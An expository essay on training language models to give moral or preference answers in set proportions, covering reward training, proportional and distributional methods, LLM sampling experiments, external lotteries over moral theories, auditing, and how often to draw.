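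Its main advantage over reward training is that it respects majorities. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers by their Borda scores, which measure how often each answer beats a randomly chosen rival. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven pairwise comparisons and blue wins six, so reward training favours red even though three of the five people put blue first.

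With only two answers, the one that 70% of people prefer always scores higher, but with four it can score lower. For example, 70% of people might rank "report him" first, "don't report him" second, and two other answers below both, while the other 30% rank "don't report him" first, the two other answers next, and "report him" last. "Report him" then ranks above an average of 2.1 other answers and "don't report him" above 2.3, so pure reward maximization would give everyone the minority's answer. A maximal lottery would still choose "report him", since 70% of people prefer it to each alternative.

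That is a good argument for maximal lotteries if the aim is to find the answer with majority support. Maximal lotteries don't help the 30%, whose answer has no chance of being chosen. Maura-Rivero and colleagues wouldn't count this as a fault, because they think a model should give an answer that a majority puts first.

### Shares in proportion to the population

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, count it as a fault that training can make a model always give the majority's answer. In their opening example, one group makes up slightly more than half the population and the other slightly less, and both reward training and Nash learning produce the larger group's answer every time. If a few people change their minds and the majority flips, the model switches completely to the other answer, whereas a policy that gave each answer in proportion to its support would barely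 change.

They ask for four properties, which they call axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** an answer's probability must not fall because someone ranks it higher.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, it must get at least as much probability.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each answer's probability must be at least some fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. An α of 1 means exact proportion.
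- **Population-bounded manipulability:** there must be a limit, depending on a group's size, to how much probability it can gain for its favourite by misreporting its preferences.

A random dictatorship, which follows one person picked by lot, satisfies all four, with an α of 1. But it needs to know everyone's first choice, and pairwise comparisons don't always reveal this. Suppose a month's grace is also available. In one population, 70% of people rank the answers report, month, don't report, and the other 30% rank them in the opposite order. In a second population, 40% rank them report, month, don't report; 30% rank them month, report, don't report; and 30% rank them don't report, report, month. In both populations, 70% prefer reporting to the month, and 70% prefer each of those to not reporting, so the totals are identical even though the first choices differ.

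Kim and colleagues therefore estimate an upper limit for the size of each group. Everyone who ranks an answer first will choose it in every comparison, so the group can't be larger than the smallest share the answer wins in any comparison. The limits here are 0.7 for reporting, 0.3 for the month and 0.3 for not reporting. Dividing each limit by their total, 1.3, gives the policy's probability for each answer.

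| | Report him | Allow him a month | Don't report him |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices, first population | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| First choices, second population | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Resulting policy | 54% | 23% | 23% |

Every group gets at least 77% of its share in either population, but in the first one the model picks an option that nobody ranks first nearly a quarter of the time. With two answers, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3 and the policy is exactly 70/30. With more answers, the guarantee can become weak. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2 divided by the number of answers, which is 0.1 for twenty answers. Their limit on manipulation is also loose, since in the worst case a group of 30% could raise its answer's share to 65%.

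A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, with 100,000 sampled comparisons per run. The win rate is how often people prefer the policy's choice to a film picked at random. Reward training had a win rate of 0.778 and Nash learning 0.771, but both had an α of 0, so at least one group got nothing. The proportional method had a win rate of 0.599 and an α of 0.49. An adjustable version moves gradually towards the majority's choice, and at that extreme it matched reward training on both measures. Misreporting gained a group an average of 0.061 in probability under reward training and 0.012 under Nash learning, but less than 0.001 at one setting of the adjustable version.

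They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and compared their method with direct preference optimization, a common way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one test, simulated evaluators chose their favourite of ten colours. In two others, GPT-4.1 compared responses that differed in expertise or style. The table shows results for the fully proportional version of their method.

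| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, direct preference optimization | α, proportional | α, direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.616 | 0.857 | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 0.761 | 0.770 | 0.143 | 0.132 |
| Style | 0.840 | 0.848 | 0.501 | 0.379 |

The win rates here are against the model before training. An α of 0.088 is better than nothing, but a colour that 10% of people like best could still appear less than 1% of the time. The improvement on expertise is tiny, and Kim and colleagues think GPT-4.1's errors in sorting the responses obscured the effect on these two tests. They describe the experiments as initial evidence that the method can work for large models.

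The lower win rates are partly unavoidable. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group a share and always choose a Condorcet winner. Their method also measures proportionality using only people's first choices, so, like the sortition model, it doesn't account for widely acceptable compromises. The month gets its 23% only because the method can't rule out that some people rank it first.

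### Training on the distribution itself

If the developer already knows that the split should be 70/30, a simpler method is to train the model on those percentages. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, does this with cross-entropy loss, which for two answers is

−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the model's probability of "report him". Training lowers the loss, which reaches its minimum of 0.61 at *q* = 0.7. At 98/2 it is 1.19, and it grows without limit as the minority answer's probability approaches zero. Unlike average reward, then, it is worst at the point where one answer takes everything.

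Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, holding back 15% of the 1,506 questions for the final test. Jo measured the error by Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move along the scale of answers to match the human answers, so confusing "a top priority" with "important" is a smaller error than confusing it with "should not be done". The average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on the unseen questions, close to the 0.12 on the questions used for training. Choosing the best single temperature for the untrained model only reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this requires knowing the human answers in advance.

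The training also carried over between topics. Jo trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion, politics or gender, and tested it on the others. The model improved in nearly every combination. Training on politics helped particularly with questions about trust in institutions, which suggests that the benefit depends on how closely people's views on the two topics are related.

Open-ended answers were harder. Jo used total variation distance for questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and it is 0.28 between 98/2 and 70/30. The trained model's average on unseen questions was 0.67, an improvement of only 7 percentage points. For a fifth of the questions, it still gave none of the human respondents' answers.

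The survey training also made the model do worse on a general knowledge test in almost every subject. The *Family Feud* training improved its score on that test, but the model then broke off about one story in three and told jokes without the punchline. A larger model might be less affected. The results are also weak evidence about moral advice, where the verdict may emerge only over several paragraphs. Jo leaves open how to match a distribution over such whole-text features, for example the political leaning of a tweet.

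### When the scorers are moral principles

Suppose the developer replaces the human evaluators with two reward models, one for the duty-based theory and one for the relationship-centred theory, and has credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in those theories. The developer sets the shares, so nobody has to estimate the size of each group from comparisons. Each reward model can also score every candidate answer, so its first choice is known. The developer can therefore easily run a random dictatorship, which is the same procedure as the sortition model and which Kim and colleagues couldn't recover from pairwise data.

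The usual way of combining reward models, a credence-weighted sum of their scores, would undo this. If each model gives 1 to the answer it ranks higher and 0 to the other, the sum is 0.7 for reporting and 0.3 for not reporting. These are the same rewards as at the start of this section, so training again gives a 100/0 split, or 98/2 with the penalty. The sum also depends on the scale of each model's scores, whereas a human evaluator's comparison counts once however strongly they feel.

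Nash learning avoids the problem of scale by counting only each reward model's ranking of the answers, with its credence as the number of votes. But if one theory has a credence above 0.5, its favourite answer wins every comparison, so the result is the same as under My Favourite Theory. When three theories' rankings form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives the same chances as Nissan-Rozen's rule, since both weight each option by the majority margin between the other two.

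A better approach is to train a separate policy on each reward model and choose between the policies by lot. Halpern and colleagues describe something similar for human disagreement, in which several reward models together reproduce the population's comparisons and software samples from the resulting policies. Applying this to moral principles is an extrapolation, but the arithmetic is encouraging. The sharpening that ruined the split within a single policy helps here, because each policy is supposed to be one-sided. If the draw is weighted 70/30 and each policy gives its own theory's answer 98% of the time, the mixture advises reporting in 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 of conversations, or about 69%. A stronger pull towards an even-handed reference model would move the mixture towards 50/50, and a weaker one would keep it closer to 70/30.

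The developer could then use Jo's loss to train a single model on the mixture's answers. Survey data cover only a few thousand questions, but reward models can supply a target for any question the developer can write. The targets would be only as good as the reward models. If the reward model for close relationships had learned to reward a warm tone instead of loyalty, 30% of the draws would go to whichever verdict sounded kinder.

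## Whether models can draw answers in set proportions

The simplest way to get a 70/30 split would be to ask for one. A developer could write in the prompt that the model should advise reporting the brother with probability 0.7 and advise against it with probability 0.3. The random sampling of tokens would then determine which advice the model gives. Most models researchers have tested can't follow an instruction like this, even when the choice has no moral content.

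### The same answer 200 times

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to choose between options with stated probabilities. They made 200 separate calls for each prompt at temperature 1. With option A at 70% and option B at 30%, GPT-4o answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. The percentages affected which answer it gave, but the answer never varied between calls with the same prompt. When asked to pick 1 or 5 with equal chances and never 2, 3 or 4, the model obeyed the ban but picked 1 every time.

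Raising the temperature wouldn't help. When the prompt asked for a 70/30 split, the raw scores for A and B differed by 14.75, which at temperature 1 makes the odds about 2.5 million to 1. Getting to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2. At 17, almost any token could come up. When the prompt gave no instruction about probabilities, the gap was only 6.5, so asking for a split made the model more one-sided.

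Jang and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o work through the draw in writing. They prompted it to make up a random number between 0 and 1 and then give the answer whose segment contained that number. For the 70/30 target, the numbers ran only from 0.23 to 0.65, all below 0.7, so the answer was A every time. On a target with five options, the model's answer matched its number in only 20% of calls.

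GPT-4o matched the target proportions much better when it described the whole distribution than when it gave one answer per call. One prompt asked for a list of 20 answers in the right proportions. Another asked for the probabilities, from which ordinary software then drew 200 answers. Both had an average total variation distance of 0.03 from the target across five tasks, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 for the eight single-answer prompts. However, the lists came out in nearly the same order each time, so taking the first item from each would again have missed the target proportions.

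This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt had already given the model the probabilities it described. In a harder test, GPT-4o had to estimate the public's answers to 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys itself. Its descriptions differed from the real results by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people and the replies were counted. Describing was more accurate, but an error of 0.22 would still be far too large for a developer who wanted answers in set proportions.

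### Worse after every stage of training

Most of the damage seems to happen when developers turn a raw model into an assistant. OLMo-2 is useful for studying this because its developers released a copy of the model from each stage. Jang and colleagues measured the average distance from five targets at each one:

| Stage of OLMo-2 (7 billion parameters) | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Raw model | 0.236 |
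| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimization | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Three other small models followed the same pattern. The distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5. The raw models weren't good at sampling either, and all three failed both of the more complicated five-option targets.

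One weakness of these comparisons is that raw models need a different style of prompt from assistants. Jang and colleagues therefore kept the prompt fixed and applied different amounts of the change that training on example answers had made to OLMo-2's weights. The distance was 0.236 with none of the change, 0.317 with all of it, and 0.410 with 125% of it.

The earlier arithmetic about rewards explains why preference optimization and reinforcement learning would favour a single answer. It can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's developers say they trained it on example answers without reinforcement learning. Perhaps training on example answers has the same effect because each prompt usually comes with one good answer. Jang and colleagues suggest training on the stated distribution instead, much as Jo did with survey answers, but they haven't tried it.

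In one exception, the assistant version of Llama 3.1 came within 2 points of the 70/30 target, closer than the raw model. This may be a coincidence, since the assistant version missed a 50/50 split by 41 points.

### Newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment on five more models, most of them newer. The table shows how often each gave its most common answer when the prompt asked for 70/30:

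| Model | Share of the most common answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% |

GPT-5.4 looks fairly close to the target, but in a separate run with the same target it missed by 13 percentage points. When asked to choose evenly among five numbers, it gave its most common answer 46% of the time instead of 20%.

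Other tests have had similar results. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions with 1,000 separate calls each, and 10 of the 11 failed on every distribution. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that changing the order of the options in the prompt changes which ones a model tends to pick. A developer who listed the duty-based theory before its rival might therefore unintentionally change how often the model picks each one.

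*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models, including three frontier models, on choices from a simple two-player game. When the prompt stated unequal probabilities, the frontier models made the same choice nearly every time, and letting models reason first made their choices more predictable. In another version, each model made ten decisions in a row and could see its earlier choices. Some models then alternated or filled quotas, which can bring the totals closer to the target but makes the next answer easy to guess.

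### Choosing who gets the kidney

Models' answers to moral questions are concentrated in the same way. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hadi Hosseini and colleagues asked models to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The 14 pairs of patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and each model judged every pair 60 times at temperature 1. Among human respondents, 17.3% of choices went against the majority. For the eight models in the comparison, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

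The human figure reflects disagreement between people, while each model's figure comes from repeated runs of one model. The comparison is fair if the question is what thousands of users would receive from a single system. The models did not always side with the human majority. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, the opposite of what most people chose. On pairs that earlier studies had found controversial, most models often favoured the patient whom most people had turned down.

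The researchers then added an option to flip a coin. People chose it fairly evenly across the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, made the models more accurate but did not teach them when people would choose to flip a coin. The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 decisions from 132 people and tested them on the same people's later decisions. With two options, the models' accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. With the coin flip included, it rose from 41–46% to 56–66%. None of the models had expressed indecision before the training, and afterwards they did so often. But more than 60% of their indecisive answers came where the human had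 made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the human had been undecided.

Even perfect accuracy on this test wouldn't produce a lottery over theories, because the models were learning to predict individual people's choices. Asking a model whether to flip a coin is also a poor substitute for flipping one, because the model can always answer no.

### Variation that nobody chose

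Some models show a good deal of uncertainty about moral questions. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. They used 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions, such as saving more people rather than fewer. They read the probabilities of the two choices directly from the model's scores and measured confidence as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the probability of the preferred choice.

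Confidence differed more between models than between dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, and Llama models were generally less so. People strongly favoured saving more lives but were much less sure whether the car should swerve or stay on course, while most models were about equally confident about both. The models' uncertainty therefore seems to depend more on how developers built and trained them than on how hard the moral question is.

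A 70/30 split gives a confidence of 0.16 on this measure, whichever option has the 70%. A developer who found that figure would know that the model was somewhat unsure, but not that any moral theory had a credence of 0.7.

Kwon and colleagues also tried adding uncertainty by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model's attention mechanism while it runs. With a dropout rate of 10%, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to average human preferences. But the uncertainty within each decision hardly changed on average. Overall uncertainty rose because the choices varied more from one scenario to another. Dropout can therefore change a model's choices, but it has no setting for the share of answers that each moral theory receives.

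Irrelevant text can also change the answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before moral questions. In clear-cut cases, the unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the action that followed a moral rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. Pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too, so much of the drop came from adding any text at all. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, changed less, and several of its tests showed no statistically significant effect.

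This is more of the accidental variation that no developer could defend. A user's complaint about the smell on the bus could change how often a small model gives each answer about the brother, even though no one had found a better argument for either theory.

Jang and colleagues used this sensitivity in their survey experiments. Their software randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the instructions. This reduced the average distance from the Pew results from 0.46 to 0.36, while changing only spaces and punctuation had very little effect. Nobody had chosen which answer each wording would trigger. A developer could search for wordings that happened to produce a 70/30 split in favor of the brother, but would have to repeat the search for the next question.

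### Letting the model reject a coin's suggestion

Researchers have also tried to correct the proportions while leaving part of the random decision to the model. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, call their method verbalized rejection sampling. It adapts a standard statistical technique in which a simple random source proposes answers and a second step discards some of them. For a 70/30 target, it would work like this:

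1. Software tosses a fair coin to propose "report him" or "don't report him".
2. A prompt gives the model the target probabilities, the coin's probabilities and the proposed answer, and asks whether to accept it.
3. If the model accepts, the software returns that answer. Otherwise it tosses the coin again.

The coin gives "report him" less often than the target requires, so the model should always accept that answer. It should accept "don't report him" three times in seven, or about 43% of the time. Out of 100 tosses, the model then accepts about 50 results of "report him" and 21 of "don't report him", which is a 70/30 split. Each accepted answer takes 1.4 tosses on average, and that average never exceeds two for any target split between two answers.

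The model still has to randomize when the coin comes up "don't report him", but its errors affect the final proportions less. If it accepts that answer 53% of the time, 10 points off the correct rate, the final share for "report him" is 65%, only 5 points from the target.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B on every target from 0% to 100%, with 100 answers for each. Llama's average error fell from about 20 points to 6. A perfect sampler would have shown an error of about 3 points by chance. The error fell by more than half in most of the other comparisons. Llama often calculated the acceptance probability wrongly, but telling it the correct method made its results slightly worse.

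The method needs a model whose decisions vary at least a little. One that always accepted "don't report him" would produce a 50/50 split, and one that always rejected it would produce 100/0. One objection is that software able to toss a fair coin can just as easily toss a weighted one. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues agree that an external sampler is efficient and unbiased where one is available, but they are interested in systems without tools and in what models can do by themselves. A developer running a moral lottery controls the surrounding software, so they have little reason to involve the model in the draw.

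### Drawing the theory outside the model

Models can sample well when given an outside source of randomness. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, the three frontier models had a randomizer and used it in every decision. Over 960 decisions with unequal probabilities, they chose the less likely action 179, 178 and 168 times, compared with an average of 166 for exact sampling. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models could use an external random seed to sample from a target distribution, although they couldn't sample from it directly.

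For a lottery over theories, the software can make the draw before the model sees the question:

1. The developer records a probability for each theory, say 0.7 for the duty-based theory and 0.3 for the relationship-centred one.
2. When a user asks a question that the lottery covers, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.7 selects the duty-based theory, and any other number selects its rival.
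3. The software sends the model the question with a description of the selected theory and an instruction to answer from it.
4. A filter checks the answer for anything unacceptable.
5. The software records what happened and returns the answer.

The answers will match the intended proportions only if the developer, not the model, specifies the probabilities. If the model estimated its own credences in each conversation, an irrelevant story about a bus could change them before the draw.

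The model also has to reason faithfully from the theory it receives. *MOREBENCH* (2025) includes a test of this, with 150 scenarios and marking criteria that experts in moral philosophy wrote for five theories. The models averaged 65.9% on Kant's duty-based ethics and 64.8% on Bentham's utilitarianism, but only 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% on Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The scores measure the quality of the reasoning, not the verdict, so a low score doesn't prove that a model would recommend the wrong action.

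Unequal ability would still distort the shares if it did affect verdicts. Suppose the model gives the duty-based verdict 98% of the time when the software selects that theory, but gives the relationship-centred verdict only 80% of the time when the software selects the relationship-centred theory. The model then advises reporting the brother in about 75% of conversations (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.2) instead of 70%, even though the software selected the theories in the right proportions. A developer should therefore test the model on each theory separately before adding that theory to the lottery.

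The filter can also distort the shares. If it blocks a fifth of the relationship-centred answers and the software then draws a theory again, the duty-based theory's share rises from 70% to about 74%. Asking the model for another answer from the same theory keeps the shares intact, provided the theory supports an acceptable answer. If it doesn't, the developer should have excluded that theory from the question before the draw.

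### Checking the shares

An auditor needs a log containing the probabilities in force, the random number, the selected theory, the model version, the full prompt, the answer and any filter decision. From these, the auditor can confirm that each number selected the right theory. But a dishonest operator could keep drawing until the preferred theory came up and record only the last number. The operator should therefore number every draw in sequence, including abandoned ones, and commit to the generator's starting value in advance.

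The log shows which theory the software selected. To find out what advice the model gave, the auditor has to read the answers or have another model sort them by verdict. The number of answers needed to estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d*, at 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Measuring a share of 70% to within 3 percentage points takes about 900 answers, and measuring it to within 1 point takes about 8,100. Jang and colleagues' experiments used 200 calls, which gives a margin of about 6 points. That is enough to distinguish a 70/30 split from 100/0, but not to approve a lottery.

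The formula assumes that each answer is drawn separately. If one draw covers a whole conversation, the auditor needs 900 conversations, however many answers each contains. If 5% of the answers giving each verdict are sorted wrongly, a true share of 70% will look like 68%, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

To tell from the answers alone whether a model draws its answers in the set proportions, the auditor has to ask it the same question about 900 times, and do the same for any other question whose shares need checking. Asking 900 different questions once each is not enough, because a model that never randomizes would also score 70% if it always sided with the duty-based theory on 630 of them and with its rival on the other 270.

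## How often to draw, and the inconsistency that follows

A developer who can draw theories in set proportions still has to decide how long each result lasts. The software could draw again for every response, or keep one result for a whole conversation, for all of one user's questions, for every question on a topic, or for all users until the next model release. The set of responses that one result covers is the unit of the draw. If the relationship-centred theory has a 30% chance in each draw, its ex ante share is 30% whichever unit the developer picks, but the choice of unit can greatly change what users read.

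### Ten thousand draws or one

The share of answers a theory ends up with will usually miss 30% by some amount. The standard deviation measures how large that miss typically is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the ex ante share and *n* is the number of separate draws. With one draw for everyone, the standard deviation is 46 percentage points, because the theory determines either all the answers or none. With 10,000 separate draws, it falls to 0.46 points, so the theory would almost always determine between 29% and 31% of the answers.

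Suppose 10,000 answers are spread evenly across 4,000 conversations, 1,000 users and 20 topics. The last two columns of the table show how often two answers to the same question within one release would contradict each other.

| Unit of the draw | Number of draws | Standard deviation of the share | Same user asks again in a new conversation | Two users ask the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
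| Response | 10,000 | 0.46 points | 42% | 42% |
| Conversation | 4,000 | 0.72 points | 42% | 42% |
| User | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0% | 42% |
| Topic | 20 | 10 points | 0% | 0% |
| Release | 1 | 46 points | 0% | 0% |

Real topics wouldn't be equal in size. If half the questions were about one topic, the standard deviation for topic draws would rise from 10 points to about 24.

Drawing once per release is fair ex ante, but one theory then decides every answer until the next model comes out. The other theory may get its turn in a later release, but that could take a long time. A theory with a 30% share has a 12% chance of not being drawn in any of six releases.

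Fairness before the event doesn't always conflict with fairness afterwards in this way. In *Fair Division of Lotteries*, Igarashi and Oh (2026) study how to divide items whose value to each person becomes known only after the division. They identify conditions under which the divisions that are envy-free in advance, meaning that nobody prefers anyone else's portion, are also the most likely to be envy-free afterwards. But chance affects only the value of the items in their problem, whereas in a release-wide draw it decides which theory gets everything, so one theory is certain to get nothing.

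A developer can get rid of most of the variation without drawing more often, by fixing in advance how many topics each theory gets. The software would pick 6 of the 20 topics at random for the relationship-centred theory and give the other 14 to the duty-based theory. Each topic still has a 30% chance of going to the relationship-centred theory, which now gets exactly 30% of the answers if every topic gets the same number of questions. The same method works for users, with 300 of every 1,000 assigned to the relationship-centred theory. This resembles how Kaczmarek and colleagues would have a donor split her fortune, except that chance still decides which topics or users each theory gets. The method can't help with a single release, because there is only one item to assign.

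### Asking again

If the software draws separately for each response at 70/30, a user who asks twice gets contradictory answers 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 for each of the two possible orders). The rate is 50% with an even split and 9.5% at 95/5. Keeping one result for the whole conversation only hides the inconsistency until the user asks again in a new conversation.

Many chat services also have a button that generates a fresh answer to the same question. A user willing to generate up to five answers has an 83% chance of seeing the minority answer at least once (1 − 0.7⁵), and is almost certain to see the majority answer. Suppose 60% of users hope to hear "don't report him" about their brother, the rest hope to hear the opposite, and everyone generates up to five answers, stopping when they get the one they want. About half of them will end up with "don't report him", although the theory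 behind that answer has a share of only 30%. The log would still show a 70/30 split across all the answers generated, even though most users had in effect chosen their own answer.

One fix is to calculate the random number from the user's account and the subject of the question, so that asking again gives the same result. The software then has to recognise "should I turn him in?" as the same question as "should I report him?", and a determined user can still get a new draw by opening a second account. Drawing once per user is simpler, but three users in ten then get the relationship-centred theory's advice on everything for as long as they keep their accounts.

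### Combinations that no theory recommends

Topic draws avoid these contradictions, but they can produce bad combinations. Suppose the developer treats reporting wrongdoing and honesty within families as separate topics. On the duty-based theory, the user should report the brother and tell him so openly. On the relationship-centred theory, the user should neither report him nor embarrass him by bringing it up.

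If the draw selects the duty-based theory for the first topic and the relationship-centred theory for the second, the model advises users to report their brothers without telling them. The secrecy is wrong under the duty-based theory, and the betrayal is wrong under the relationship-centred theory, and even worse when done behind the brother's back. This combination has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and if it occurs, everyone who asks both questions gets the same bad advice. Drawing separately for each response can also produce it, but only for some users.

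Differing stakes create a similar problem even when the questions are unrelated. Newberry and Ord warn that making decisions separately can lead to a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. For example, a tax question might be worth 9 points to the duty-based theory and 1 to its rival, and a family question the reverse. There is again a 21% chance that each theory wins only the question worth less to it. Each then gets 1 point, but would have got 9 if the wins had been swapped. Removing dominated options from each decision separately wouldn't help, because each answer is best according to one of the theories.

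Drawing once for a larger set of questions avoids such losses only if the theories' delegates can bargain over the whole set. Since one bargain can't cover everything, Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense about scale, and calling on the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options are reasonably clear. A developer following this advice would at least put closely linked questions into one draw, such as whether to report a brother and whether to tell him about it.

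### The cost of switching

Changing theories partway through something can also waste effort. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $10 and the other contains fake money. Someone thinks there is a 55% chance that the $10 is in the first envelope and a 45% chance that it is in the second. They can buy either envelope for $1, and then have 100 chances to swap it for the other at $1 per swap.

The best plan is to buy the first envelope and keep it, which earns $4.50 on average. Even buying and keeping the second earns $3.50. Suppose instead that they draw between the envelopes at 55/45 on each of the 100 occasions and pay to swap whenever they draw the one they don't have. Each draw leads to a swap 49.5% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45), so the swaps cost about $50 in total. The final envelope contains the money 50.5% of the time, so they lose about $45 on average.

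An agent that redraws at every step could behave similarly. Suppose the user has asked it to deal with the brother's claim. It first draws the duty-based theory and sends a report to the benefits office. After the next draw, it retracts the report and sends the brother a reassuring message, and after another it files the report again. The office then has the brother's name, the brother has been misled, and he may still be claiming the money.

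If the duty-based theory has a 70% chance of winning each draw and the relationship-centred theory 30%, redrawing at every step of a 20-step task would change the theory about eight times. Suppose the final state of the task is worth 10 points to the theory that wins the last draw and 0 to the other, and each change takes a quarter of a point from both. Redrawing at each step then gives the duty-based theory an average of 5 points and the relationship-centred theory 1. Drawing once at the start gives them 7 and 3. Each theory has the same chance of deciding the final state either way, so redrawing only lowers both averages.

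The lottery's defenders can reasonably reply that successive moral choices needn't share one prize. They may be more like a series of new pairs of envelopes, with $10 at stake in the first, $100 in the second and $1 in the third, and no fee for changing one's mind between pairs. Advice to one family doesn't undo advice to another, so the envelope case doesn't count against drawing separately for each family.

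It is still an objection to redrawing within a task, and the harm can be moral as well as financial. If each change of theory involves breaking a small promise, and both theories count that as slightly wrong, enough changes could add up to something worse than following either theory throughout. An agent should therefore draw once per task and pass the result to any other agents it enlists.

It isn't always clear where a task ends. An assistant might manage a family's affairs for years, and if it kept one theory throughout, a single draw would again decide too much. A sensible rule would be to redraw only when the new theory wouldn't have to reverse work already under way. Even then, an agent that follows one theory for a long time may have a reason, on that theory, to make its decisions hard to reverse, for instance by signing long contracts. Such commitments would reduce the influence of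 the next theory drawn, so the developer would have to limit them in advance.

### One answer or all of them together

The problems described so far affect different people. A user notices a contradiction, while a developer notices that the shares have come out wrong. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whose point of view should count, and calls this the moral proxy problem. A machine that has no moral responsibility of its own acts on someone's behalf, but it is often unclear whose. It might be acting for a "low-level agent", such as the user or the kind of person it has replaced, or for a "high-level agent", such as a designer or regulator who controls the behaviour of many machines.

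Thoma's main example is an automated rescue centre that has to send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first accident, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves more people on average, but Thoma thinks someone facing this choice once could reasonably pick the first to be sure of saving somebody.

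Suppose a designer has to settle 100 such cases in advance, always choosing the same way, and the outcomes are independent. Choosing the first accident every time saves exactly 100 people. Choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so avoiding the risk now looks unreasonable. Thoma concludes that machines acting for individuals may sometimes need to avoid risk, while machines acting for designers should choose the option with the best average outcome.

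The choice between a lottery and a month's grace for the brother has the same structure if the month scores 4 under each theory and an even lottery averages 5. Under a theory that allows for risk aversion, the month might be the better choice in a single conversation, but over thousands of separate draws the lottery is almost certain to score higher overall.

This argument requires the draws to be independent. If one draw settles every conversation, the developer takes the same gamble as a single user, but on a much larger scale. Thoma's high-level view can therefore support separate draws for different users, but not a single draw for the whole release.

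The two main arguments for the low-level view concern responsibility and neutrality. First, it seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only in aggregate across many users. Someone who has reported her brother can hardly justify it to him by saying that 30% of other users got the opposite advice. Second, where reasonable people disagree, companies could leave the decision to users, for example through adjustable ethics settings. Thoma adds that users should then be able to set their attitude to risk as well. Someone who would never toss a coin over their brother could turn the lottery off. Without such settings, Thoma finds it attractive to adopt the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes to risk when choosing for someone else, which for the brother might well mean the month.

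The high-level view matches what developers actually do, since they cannot avoid settling thousands of answers at once. Another of Thoma's examples shows how ignoring this can do harm. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such cases, that policy would kill about 300 people on average, compared with 200 for changing lanes. But the high-level view also gives companies and regulators control over decisions that individuals used to make, and some of the results will conflict with what those individuals would choose even after careful thought.

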